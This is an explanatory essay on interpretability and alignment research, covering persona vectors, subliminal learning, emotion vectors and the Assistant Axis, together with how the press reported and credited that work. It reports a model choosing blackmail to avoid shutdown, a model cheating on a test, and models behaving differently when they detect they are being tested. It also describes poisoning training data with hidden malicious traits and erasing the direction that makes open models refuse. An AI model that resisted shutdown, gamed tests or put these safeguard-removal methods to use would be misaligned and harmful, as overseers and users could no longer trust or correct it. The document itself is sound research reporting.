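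The researchers then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as consultants and reviewers. The model's default character was almost at the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across the roles.

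Next, they simulated long conversations. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely but not certain. The correlations between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon personas, for example, are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Researchers can therefore use the axis to detect a change of character that nobody named in advance, but not to tell whether the new character is dangerous.

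To limit drift, they used what they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

$v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection that capping allows. If $\tau = 3$ and the projection is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is $-1$, so the formula adds one unit of $v$ and raises the projection to 3. Unlike ordinary steering, which alters every reply, capping changes the activations only when the model moves too far from its Assistant character.

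The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to do harm. According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama, while scores on four tests of ability held steady. The paper reports a reduction of nearly 60%, but these figures are closer to the "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's own summary.

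### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues extended this kind of research to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, in their experiments on emotion concepts. They also controlled more carefully for irrelevant differences between texts by recording the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, finding the main directions in which these varied, and removing those directions from the emotion vectors.

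To check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers gave Claude messages that differed only by a single number. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and felt great. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy.

The researchers also confirmed that the moment before a reply is a good time to measure. Readings taken then correlated with the emotion in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. But the vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the researchers found no lasting internal mood. They stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

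The researchers measured how much steering changed Claude's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities and turning its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Helping someone cheat elderly people out of their savings scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

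In one test of dangerous behavior, an AI email assistant learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible had a compromising secret. The model chose blackmail 22% of the time, according to the news site The Decoder. Strengthening a vector for despair raised that rate, and strengthening one for calm lowered it. Anthropic suggested watching for spikes in such vectors as an early warning.

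### Use in testing a new model

Anthropic was already using vectors like these to assess models before release. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as one in which an AI agent realizes it is being tested and one in which it does not. The researchers took the difference between the activations for the paired prompts to get a vector for test awareness. They made two more vectors, one for monitoring and one for behaving differently when unobserved.

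Anthropic then suppressed each vector during the model's safety tests. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it behaved somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. Even so, it misbehaved less than the two previous Claude models did without any steering. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the figures may not match the released model.

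Anthropic also used emotion vectors in the same assessment. When the model kept failing at a task, its activations showed growing desperation, which dropped once it found a way to cheat on the test. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, reports that steering the model toward positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, apparently because it deliberated less, while steering it toward negative emotions made it take fewer. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, by the same writer, lists persona vectors among the tools Anthropic used to study episodes of apparent distress.

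These are all ways of examining a model, not preventative steering. The basic subtraction is older than the fellows' paper, so Anthropic could have built the test-awareness vectors without the paper. The emotion vectors are more closely connected to it, through Chen and Lindsey.

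## How the results were announced, reported and credited

Cloud and colleagues published their subliminal learning results on July 22, 2025, on both Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog and LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Evans announced the results in a thread on X, and a public quiz let anyone try to find the hidden signals. Anthropic's company account also posted about the paper.

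Ten days later, Anthropic took the lead in presenting persona vectors. It announced the work on its main website and promoted it in an 11-post thread on X.

### Where the fellows appeared

The subliminal learning post begins with the names of its eight authors and states, before the introduction, that the research was part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Anthropic named no authors in its persona vectors post. The text uses "we" throughout, first for the company ("At Anthropic, we try to shape our models' characteristics") and then for the people who wrote the paper. Readers learn only from a one-sentence acknowledgment at the end that fellows led the research.

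The thread gave fuller credit, according to a copy on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Anthropic named all five authors and credited Chen and Arditi with leading the research through the Fellows program. The thread then linked to a call for new fellows from earlier that week and to a notice about hiring for an "AI psychiatry" team, so it also served as a recruitment ad.

Anthropic later moved program credits closer to the start of its posts. Its January 2026 post on the *Assistant axis* mentions the MATS and Fellows programs in the opening.

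### Early questions on LessWrong

Cloud and colleagues answered questions under their LessWrong post, so the paper got some public technical review well before any journal published it. One reader repeated the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano and found that the student named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than the original model did. But the student also named the owl as its *least* favorite animal 1.05% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original. The student might therefore just have become more likely to say "owl", though Feng's short-story test later eased that doubt.

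Another reader complained that the theorem explained little because it allows an effect close to zero. One of the authors agreed that the theorem could not have predicted the experimental results, but said it still rules out half of the possible outcomes. The author had also described a similar setup to two leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked whether imitating the teacher on some inputs could move the student away from it on others. Both incorrectly answered yes, which suggests that the theorem is less obvious than it looks.

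The moderators "curated" the post, LessWrong's way of recommending something to all its readers.

### Owls, numbers and a vaccine

The programmer Simon Willison linked to the subliminal learning paper on the day it came out and called its diagram of the owl experiment the year's best illustrative figure so far.

The same diagram labels the student a "GPT-4.1 model" instead of "GPT-4.1 nano". This may be why Nature Asia, Live Science and The Verge all wrote that the researchers had used GPT-4.1.

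Persona vectors are harder to explain than subliminal learning, because readers must first accept that a model has an internal state and that directions in it can be measured. Anthropic used familiar cases and a comparison in its post to make the idea easier to follow. The post opened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had called itself "Sydney", declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail, and with xAI's Grok, which had briefly called itself "MechaHitler". These examples had little to do with the two small models in the paper, but VentureBeat used both, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Investigates How Large Language Models Develop a Character* (2025) also mentions Sydney.

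Anthropic described preventative steering as "loosely analogous to giving the model a vaccine" and wrote of giving the model "a dose of 'evil'". InfoQ quoted the passage, and VentureBeat wrote that the method "vaccinates" the model. PC Gamer and ZME Science used this language in their headlines, *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* and *Anthropic says it's vaccinating its AI with evil data*.

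The headlines left out the word "loosely" from the vaccine comparison. The word mattered because a vaccine works by getting the body to learn from it, whereas preventative steering keeps the model from learning. ZME Science's headline has two further problems. It treats the evil data as the dose, but the dose is the vector, and the data is what the model needs protection from. It also says Anthropic was vaccinating "its AI", when the models were Alibaba's and Meta's.

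The researchers used the word "evil" themselves. PC Gamer counted 181 uses of it in the 60-page persona vectors paper. Evans had also used it for subliminal learning, writing on X that three-digit numbers could transmit "a love for owls, or evil tendencies". The Verge used the phrase "evil tendencies" the next day, and Live Science used it later. Evans also compared the effect to learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga, and Language Log used that line as the title of its post.

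Some writers copied the announcement, including the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), whose *Subliminal Learning in AIs* reproduced the team's summary word for word and added only two sentences. He therefore repeated its overstatement that the effect "only occurs" when teacher and student share a base model. The Decoder also used "only", while Nature's press release in April 2026 used "mainly".

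### Secret messages

The word "subliminal" comes from psychology, where it describes stimuli too faint or brief for a person to notice. It fits because human readers cannot see the trait in the data. But it also suggests that somebody is sending a message, and several headlines repeated that suggestion, including *AI models are secretly messaging each other* in Tom's Guide and *AI models can secretly infect each other* on the Fox News site (Knutsson, 2025).

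In the experiments, no model deliberately sent a message to another. A commenter on Schneier's blog made a similar mistake, calling the effect "very convoluted steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, which requires a sender who knows the message, and by Cloud's account the teacher does not.

The idea of secret messages may also have affected how outside experts understood the risk. Huseyin Atakan Varol of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan told Live Science that attackers could slip subliminal messages into the web pages that a chatbot finds when it searches. But search results go into the model's prompt, and Cloud and colleagues had found no effect when the data was placed there. Attackers would have to get the messages into the training data instead.

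Adam Gleave, who founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was more measured in his comments to the same publication. He was not surprised that a concept could become accidentally linked to some numbers, because networks have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, but he found the strength of the effect interesting.

The most alarming quotations came from student models with misaligned teachers. The Verge's report, *A new study just upended AI safety* (Field, 2025), opened with a student model's recommendations to sell drugs, murder a spouse, eliminate humanity and eat glue. Much later, the article reported that such answers were 10 times as common as in the control group.

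Field's opening connects these answers to a list of three-digit numbers. But in the launch post, the sample misaligned answers appear with the experiment on math reasoning, so the article seems to have combined the most surprising data with the most shocking output from a different experiment. Live Science put the advice to murder a husband in the headlines of both its articles, in 2025 and 2026.

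Cloud's comments were less alarming than the headlines. Cloud told Scientific American that the effect was not necessarily a reason for public concern, though it showed how little anyone understands about what happens inside these models. Field had written that the result might require developers to change how they train "most or all AI systems". Cloud gave VentureBeat much narrower advice, for developers who fine-tune a model on data from another version of the same base model. They should ask whether that version has traits they don't want and, if so, use a different model to write the data. Cloud said developers who don't train this way may not need to change anything.

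### Who got the credit

The Decoder covered the persona vectors post in *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*. The table compares this article with seven others. The first six rows are about subliminal learning and the last two about persona vectors.

| Outlet | Date | Headline or opening words | Credited | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field, The Verge | July 23, 2025 | "A new study just upended AI safety" | Truthful AI and the Fellows program | GPT-4.1 |
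| VentureBeat | 2025 | "A new study by Anthropic" | Anthropic | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 |
| The Decoder | 2025 | "AI models can pick up hidden behaviors from seemingly harmless data" | The Fellows program "and other institutions" | GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen2.5 |
| Live Science | 2025 | "AI models can send subliminal messages that teach other AIs to be 'evil'" | Anthropic and Truthful AI | GPT-4.1, Qwen |
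| Scientific American | November 2025 | "Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers" | Cloud, as an "Anthropic research fellow" | None |
| Live Science | 2026 | "AI can learn violent tendencies from each other" | Cloud of Anthropic, Evans of Truthful AI | GPT-4.1 |
| VentureBeat | 2025 | "New persona vectors from Anthropic" | Anthropic in the headline, the Fellows program in the text | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 |
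| The Decoder | 2025 | "Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors" | Anthropic | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 |

VentureBeat credited subliminal learning to Anthropic and persona vectors to the Fellows program, while The Decoder did the reverse. The subliminal learning post credited the program near the top, and Anthropic's persona vectors post mentioned the fellows only at the end, so the placement of the credit cannot fully explain how the outlets assigned it.

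But readers of the persona vectors post could easily overlook the fellows. InfoQ attributed the research to "Anthropic engineers", and ZME Science said the company considered preventative steering the best way to stop models from developing harmful traits. PC Gamer did name the Fellows program, and in November DeepLearning.AI named Chen and all five institutions in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*.

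Crediting persona vectors to "Anthropic" is incomplete but not absurd, since the company paid the two lead researchers, employed their supervisor and published the post. The same credit is more misleading for subliminal learning, because Marks was the only author employed by Anthropic. VentureBeat called the paper "the Anthropic study", and Willison called it a "new alignment paper from Anthropic". The OECD's database of AI incidents also names only Anthropic in the title of its entry, *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Models Can Inherit Hidden Behaviors Through 'Subliminal Learning'* (2025), although the entry's AI-generated summary mentions "partner institutions".

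Press coverage sometimes credited Truthful AI's work to the University of California, Berkeley. Tom's Guide attributed the study to "Anthropic, UC Berkeley, and others", and in 2026 Live Science described Truthful AI as the university's AI safety group. On X, Evans describes Truthful AI as a group in Berkeley, the city, and separately lists an affiliation with the university, which may explain the confusion.

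Most of the articles named the models, but several misreported which ones could pass on traits. VentureBeat wrote that a trait would transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1, but the team had found no reliable transfer between those two. Live Science suggested in 2025 that OpenAI's models could influence one another in general. The Decoder wrote that teacher and student must share an architecture, but two networks can have the same architecture and completely different weights. Scientific American named no models but described the condition correctly, using the example of separately fine-tuned versions of one base model.

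VentureBeat also reported that Anthropic had suggested it would use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude. Anthropic had made no such promise. In the sentence VentureBeat quoted as support, Anthropic wrote only that the vectors give researchers "some handle" on where models get their personalities. The inference was natural, because Anthropic had mentioned Claude just before that sentence.

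### Publication in *Nature*

The subliminal learning paper had a second round of publicity when *Nature* published it on April 15, 2026. The journal also ran a commentary, "Bad influence: LLMs can transmit malicious traits using hidden signals", by Oskar Hollinsworth and Samuel Bauer of FAR.AI. Hollinsworth had reviewed the paper for the journal.

Hollinsworth gave Live Science a new analogy, in which a professor talks only about underwater basket weaving in class but drinks and gambles outside it. After the course, some of the students find they are addicted to alcohol and gambling too. This analogy explains why the result is surprising better than the talk of secret messages does, because the professor isn't trying to pass anything on.

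Hollinsworth also described how an attacker could misuse the effect. The attacker could fine-tune a model to have a hidden malicious goal, use it to write a useful dataset, and publish the data. Anyone who then fine-tuned the same base model on that data might train the goal into their own model. But Hollinsworth thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

Credit for the paper became even less consistent. In its press release, Nature Asia named "Alex Cloud and colleagues" but no institution. The education site DAIR.AI attributed the paper to "Evans and colleagues", although Evans is the last author. Huxley's *Hidden codes of destructiveness* credited the research to Hollinsworth and Bauer, who had only written about it.

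Anthropic (2026) announced the publication on X as "research we co-authored". This was accurate and claimed less credit for the company than much of the press had given it, but the post did not mention the Fellows program. Cloud and Le were working at Anthropic by then, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that they had done the original research as outsiders on a stipend.

### What the view count measures

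Anthropic's post on X had about 436,600 views and 2,600 likes when a news aggregator captured it, apparently four days after publication. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same person more than once. The view count is therefore an upper limit on how many people saw the post, and a poor measure of how many opened the paper.

The company's audience is also hard to separate from Evans's, because Anthropic's post quoted the first post of Evans's thread. Evans had posted it about 20 minutes earlier, judging by the timestamps in the posts' ID numbers. Some people who saw Anthropic's post would have seen Evans's anyway, and others may have found Evans through Anthropic.

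Publication in *Nature* is a different kind of evidence, because reviewers had to examine the work. But editors of such journals also look for results of wide interest, and this one had been in the news for months. If Anthropic's publicity contributed to that coverage, it could also have indirectly helped the paper get into the journal.

Views and headlines show how much attention a paper got and who received the credit, but estimating what Anthropic's channels added would require knowing how the same paper would have done without them. The owl experiment was easy to retell, Evans had a following, and The Verge reported heavy discussion among researchers within hours, so the paper might have spread widely even if Anthropic had posted nothing. The closest available comparison is with similar papers that no AI company's account promoted.

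## How the two results compare with work from independent programs

Emergent misalignment is the result from outside the fellowship that most resembles subliminal learning. Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Evans worked on both papers, and each paper reports a strange side effect of fine-tuning a well-known commercial model, with examples that are easy to retell. But Truthful AI led the emergent misalignment project, and the team released its results in February 2025, before Anthropic's first cohort was due to start.

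### Emergent misalignment without the fellowship

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented *Emergent Misalignment* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Nature* then published a revised version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, on January 14, three months before the subliminal learning paper. The emergent misalignment work took almost 11 months to go from first release to journal publication, compared with almost nine for subliminal learning. *Nature* ran a commentary on each.

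Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning also drew similar early responses. Willison (2025) blogged about emergent misalignment on the day Evans announced it, as he later did for subliminal learning. The monthly review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) named emergent misalignment its paper of the month for February and subliminal learning its paper of the month for July. A surprising result from this group could therefore reach *Nature* and a wide audience without the Fellows program.

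Betley and colleagues drew on several sources for much of the support that Anthropic offered its fellows in one package. In their acknowledgments, they report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave Betley and Evans a grant. Constellation hosted the team, and OpenAI provided compute credits. One author, Daniel Tan, worked on the project as a MATS fellow.

Anthropic had some influence on this paper as well. Its acknowledgments list feedback from Marks, who later supervised the subliminal learning project, and from an audience at Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The papers being compared therefore share several authors, a style of research, a journal and some of the advice they received, but differ in their lead researchers, funding and release date.

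Independent programs don't deserve much of the credit for the idea either. Betley and Sztyber-Betley made the initial finding. Tan helped create the datasets, train the models and run the experiments, and is listed as second author on the conference paper and fourth in *Nature*. Even so, MATS and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Warncke works, both list the paper among their research, so adding up each organization's successes would count it more than once.

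### Number sequences before the owls

The version that Betley's team submitted to *Nature* in April 2025 included a forerunner of the owl experiment. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of the resulting examples, with the instruction removed. The fine-tuned models gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially when the questions were formatted like the training data. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o wrote with no instruction, or when told to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment.

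This is very close to Cloud and colleagues' design, including the control students whose teacher had no special prompt. The big difference is that the "evil" dataset was full of numbers such as 666 and 911. A student could have become misaligned because of what those numbers mean to people, just as it could if trained on hateful text.

Cloud and colleagues added the filtering, the harmless traits, the tests across base models and the theorem. But the idea of training a model on another model's numbers probably came to the project from Truthful AI rather than Anthropic or the fellows. It is unclear who first suspected that the numbers didn't need to look evil.

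### What the referees said

*Nature* also published the referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with the team's replies. One referee recommended acceptance and called the amount of follow-up work a notable sign of the paper's significance. Early attention can therefore help a paper get into a journal, so publication in *Nature* isn't a measure of reach entirely separate from that attention.

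Another referee had substantial reservations. Arditi's work at MATS had already traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, so the referee found it unsurprising that training on a narrow dataset could remove a model's safeguards in general. The behavior of models trained on insecure code weakens this objection. They usually still refuse openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent questions, which is the opposite of what losing the ability to refuse would produce.

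The same referee asked for an explanation of the effect and for possible defenses. In the published paper, Betley and colleagues cite persona vectors on both points, as evidence that directions in activation space influence emergent misalignment and as a way to reduce it. The fellows' paper had built on the work on emergent misalignment, and it then helped Betley and colleagues interpret the effect. The two papers are therefore less useful as separate cases, because the success of one could have contributed to the success of the other.

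### Persona vectors and two papers from MATS

Persona vectors have two close predecessors from MATS, which runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and offers some participants a longer extension in London. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced a method called contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They collected pairs of examples, one showing a behavior and one not, such as an invented answer and a factual one. For each pair they subtracted the activations for the second example from those for the first, then averaged the differences:

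$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so this calculation is essentially the one that produces a persona vector. The researchers added a multiple of $v$ to the activations of Llama 2 Chat at every token after the user's prompt. Positive multiples strengthened the behavior, and negative ones weakened it. The method had an effect even when combined with fine-tuning and system prompts, and it reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Their forum post about the work, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024), reported that a sycophancy vector changed the model's sycophancy more effectively than either fine-tuning or putting examples in the prompt.

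Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found, for each model, a single direction that controlled whether it refused. If $r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could erase it from the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 3)$, the projection is 3.6. Subtracting $3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(-0.16, 0.12)$, whose projection onto $r$ is zero. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Erasing it had little effect on other abilities, so anyone who downloads such a model can switch off its refusals without making it much less useful.

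By early 2024, researchers already had vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, two of the three traits that the persona vectors team focused on. In its summary, the team described its results on monitoring and controlling a model in use as in line with prior work, and it did not present steering as new.

"Persona Vectors" automates the extraction of trait vectors. Contrastive activation addition requires someone to assemble suitable pairs of examples for each behavior, while the persona vectors pipeline needs only a trait's name and description. This makes it much easier to try a new trait, though the resulting vectors aren't necessarily better.

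The team's more important addition was using the vectors to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's character, predict which data would cause a change, and prevent it. Emergent misalignment had given researchers a pressing reason to want this, but it was discovered after Panickssery and Arditi did their work at MATS. The fellows started with a better-developed technique and a new problem to apply it to, neither of which came from the program.

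The papers in this comparison use the same basic technique, and the refusal paper shares a lead researcher, Arditi, with the persona vectors paper. Arditi had already led a strong interpretability project at MATS, so the Fellows program did not have to teach him how. Nearly everything else differs, including the host, mentors, date and research question.

Company programs and independent ones overlap somewhat. Arditi and colleagues did the refusal research in a MATS group run by Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, according to their forum preview of the paper. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic co-wrote the paper on contrastive activation addition. A reader commenting on *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of who writes papers with whom, pointed out that nonprofit fellowships recruit mentors from other institutions. A newcomer could therefore work with researchers at AI companies without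 joining a company's fellowship.

### The rest of the first cohort

Comparing the two results with other work from the same cohort comes closest to holding the host organization constant. Anthropic's program page also credits fellows with work on agentic misalignment, open-source circuit tracing and a rapid response to jailbreaks. The jailbreak work probably predates the program, so it doesn't belong in the comparison. The other two projects came out in May and June 2025, before the second cohort was due to start.

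Agentic misalignment became widely known, partly because models in one test resorted to blackmail. Betley and colleagues cite it at the start of their *Nature* paper. Circuit tracing is mainly a tool for finding the steps a model took toward an output, so its influence should show up more in how researchers use it than in headlines. The July 2025 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* listed persona vectors among the month's highlights, along with research on attribution graphs, the diagrams that circuit tracing produces, but placed subliminal learning above both.

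Subliminal learning also appears to be the only one of these papers published in *Nature*. Neither Anthropic's hosting nor its promotion explains why subliminal learning reached further than persona vectors, which also came from the Fellows program and got the bigger launch.

Most fellows' work never gets this much attention. According to Anthropic's latest figures, at least 130 fellows have published. The company names six pieces of work at the top of its program page, including subliminal learning and circuit tracing but not persona vectors. Fellows share papers, so the total number of papers is below 130, but six is still a small selection.

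Projects in the same cohort are also hard to compare, because they had different mentors and outside partners and may have used very different shares of the pooled research budget. The closest comparison might be between two projects with authors in common. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, from July 2025, has 14 authors, including Chen, Arditi and Sleight, according to dblp. But those three led persona vectors, so they probably did different amounts of work on the two projects.

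### Venues and citation counts

Comparing the papers by citations would require counts from the same database on the same day, and no such set appears to be public. MATS lists a citation count for the emergent misalignment paper but leaves the field blank for its two steering papers, and Anthropic gives no counts for its fellows' work.

| Paper | Program credited | First release | Age in early December 2026 | Venue | Public citation count |
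|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | MATS | December 2023 | 36 months | ACL 2024 | None from MATS |
| Refusal direction | MATS | April 2024 | 31 months | NeurIPS 2024 | None from MATS |
| Emergent misalignment | MATS, for one author | February 2025 | 21 months | ICML 2025; *Nature*, January 2026 | 127, undated |
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic Fellows | July 2025 | 16 months | *Nature*, April 2026 | None from Anthropic |
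| Persona vectors | Anthropic Fellows | July 2025 | 16 months | Still a preprint when Betley and colleagues cited it in January 2026 | None from Anthropic |

A paper's citation count depends heavily on its age. If both papers had received a steady eight citations a month, the contrastive activation addition paper would have 288 by now and the persona vectors paper 128. Dividing each count by the paper's age corrects for this, but only if the date of the count is known.

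The 127 citations for emergent misalignment show the problem. MATS displays the number beside research from the end of May 2026, 15 months after the paper's release. If the count was up to date then, the rate was

$$\frac{127}{15} \approx 8.5 \text{ citations a month}$$

If MATS had last updated the total after ten months, the rate would be 12.7, or about 50% higher. The total also may or may not include citations of the *Nature* version. The figure shows that many researchers used the result, but it can't show whether emergent misalignment outperformed subliminal learning.

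Other measures cover only some of the papers. Paper Digest, a service that tracks research literature, ranked contrastive activation addition tenth among the most influential papers from ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, the post about it scored 125 in readers' votes, and the preview of the refusal paper scored 257. So both MATS papers had an audience among specialists. Votes on that forum can't sensibly be converted into views on X, though, because the two mean very different things.

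Both MATS papers were in the proceedings of major conferences, a stronger formal venue than persona vectors had by January 2026. Persona vectors had far more general press coverage, so which program looks more successful depends on the measure.

Reuse is perhaps the most informative measure, and the programs overlap here too. Researchers at MATS worked on the steering-vector account of subliminal learning, and others from MATS and Goodfire investigated why preventative steering works. Both groups thought the fellows' results were worth months of their own time, which is better evidence of scientific value than a view count.

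### Evans, timing and hindsight

Evans was well known before any of these papers. In 2022, he, Hilton and Stephanie Lin published TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human falsehoods, which the emergent misalignment team later used as one of its measures. He also had a following on X. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, has interviewed him at length about emergent misalignment and subliminal learning.

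Of the five papers in the table, the three with Evans as an author got more general attention than the other two. Two of those three came through Anthropic's fellowship, so either Evans or the company could explain the attention. Emergent misalignment had Evans but not the fellowship, and it got at least as much attention. Agentic misalignment came from Anthropic without Evans and still became widely known. Both probably help, but there are too few papers to tell how much.

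The 2025 papers also benefited from their timing. Chatbots had more users by then, and the field of AI safety had grown, so more people could read, cite and report on a new result. Contrastive activation addition has had more time to be cited, but it came out when fewer researchers were working on such questions, and dividing citations by months since publication does not correct for that.

The subjects also differ in how easily they reach a general audience. A model that recommends murder after training on bad code makes a better news story than an improved way to steer Llama 2. Science Media Centre Spain gathered outside experts' reactions to emergent misalignment for journalists, and the model's striking answers gave those experts something concrete to discuss. The refusal result may matter just as much for safety, but it lacks an example as memorable as the owls in the subliminal learning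 result.

The hardest problem is that the two findings are under discussion *because* they succeeded. Suppose a cohort produces ten papers, and each has a 20% chance of becoming widely known, whatever its host does. The chance that at least two become widely known is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

So a program with no effect on reach would have two hits more than half the time. The numbers are invented, but any program with enough papers will have a few that stand out.

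Choosing comparison papers in the same way does not solve this. The MATS papers are included because they resemble persona vectors, but they are also among the program's better-known work. The commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* estimated that MATS had contributed to about 185 papers. The best two of 185 should be more impressive than the best two of ten, even if both programs are equally good at supporting research. A fairer comparison would include every paper from both programs over the same period.

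Nobody seems to have compared the two results with work from independent programs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist from outside the field, audits 17 AI safety talent programs, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows. The specialist found no study that could show whether the programs work, and argues that they could study their past applicants cheaply and without slowing down their current work.

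### A paper from both programs

The Assistant Axis would be hard to place in a comparison between the Fellows program and independent programs, because Anthropic credits it to both MATS and the Fellows program. Lu, the first author, was a MATS fellow, and Lindsey, who had supervised the persona vectors work, was a senior author. Anthropic announced the work on its main website, and the team offered a public demonstration with Neuronpedia.

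The same paper benefited from independent training, a company mentor and company publicity, and it extended a method that the first cohort had developed from earlier work at MATS. Anyone comparing the two programs would have to credit the paper to both, divide the credit or leave it out. Each program has so few prominent papers that this decision alone could change which one appears to have done better.
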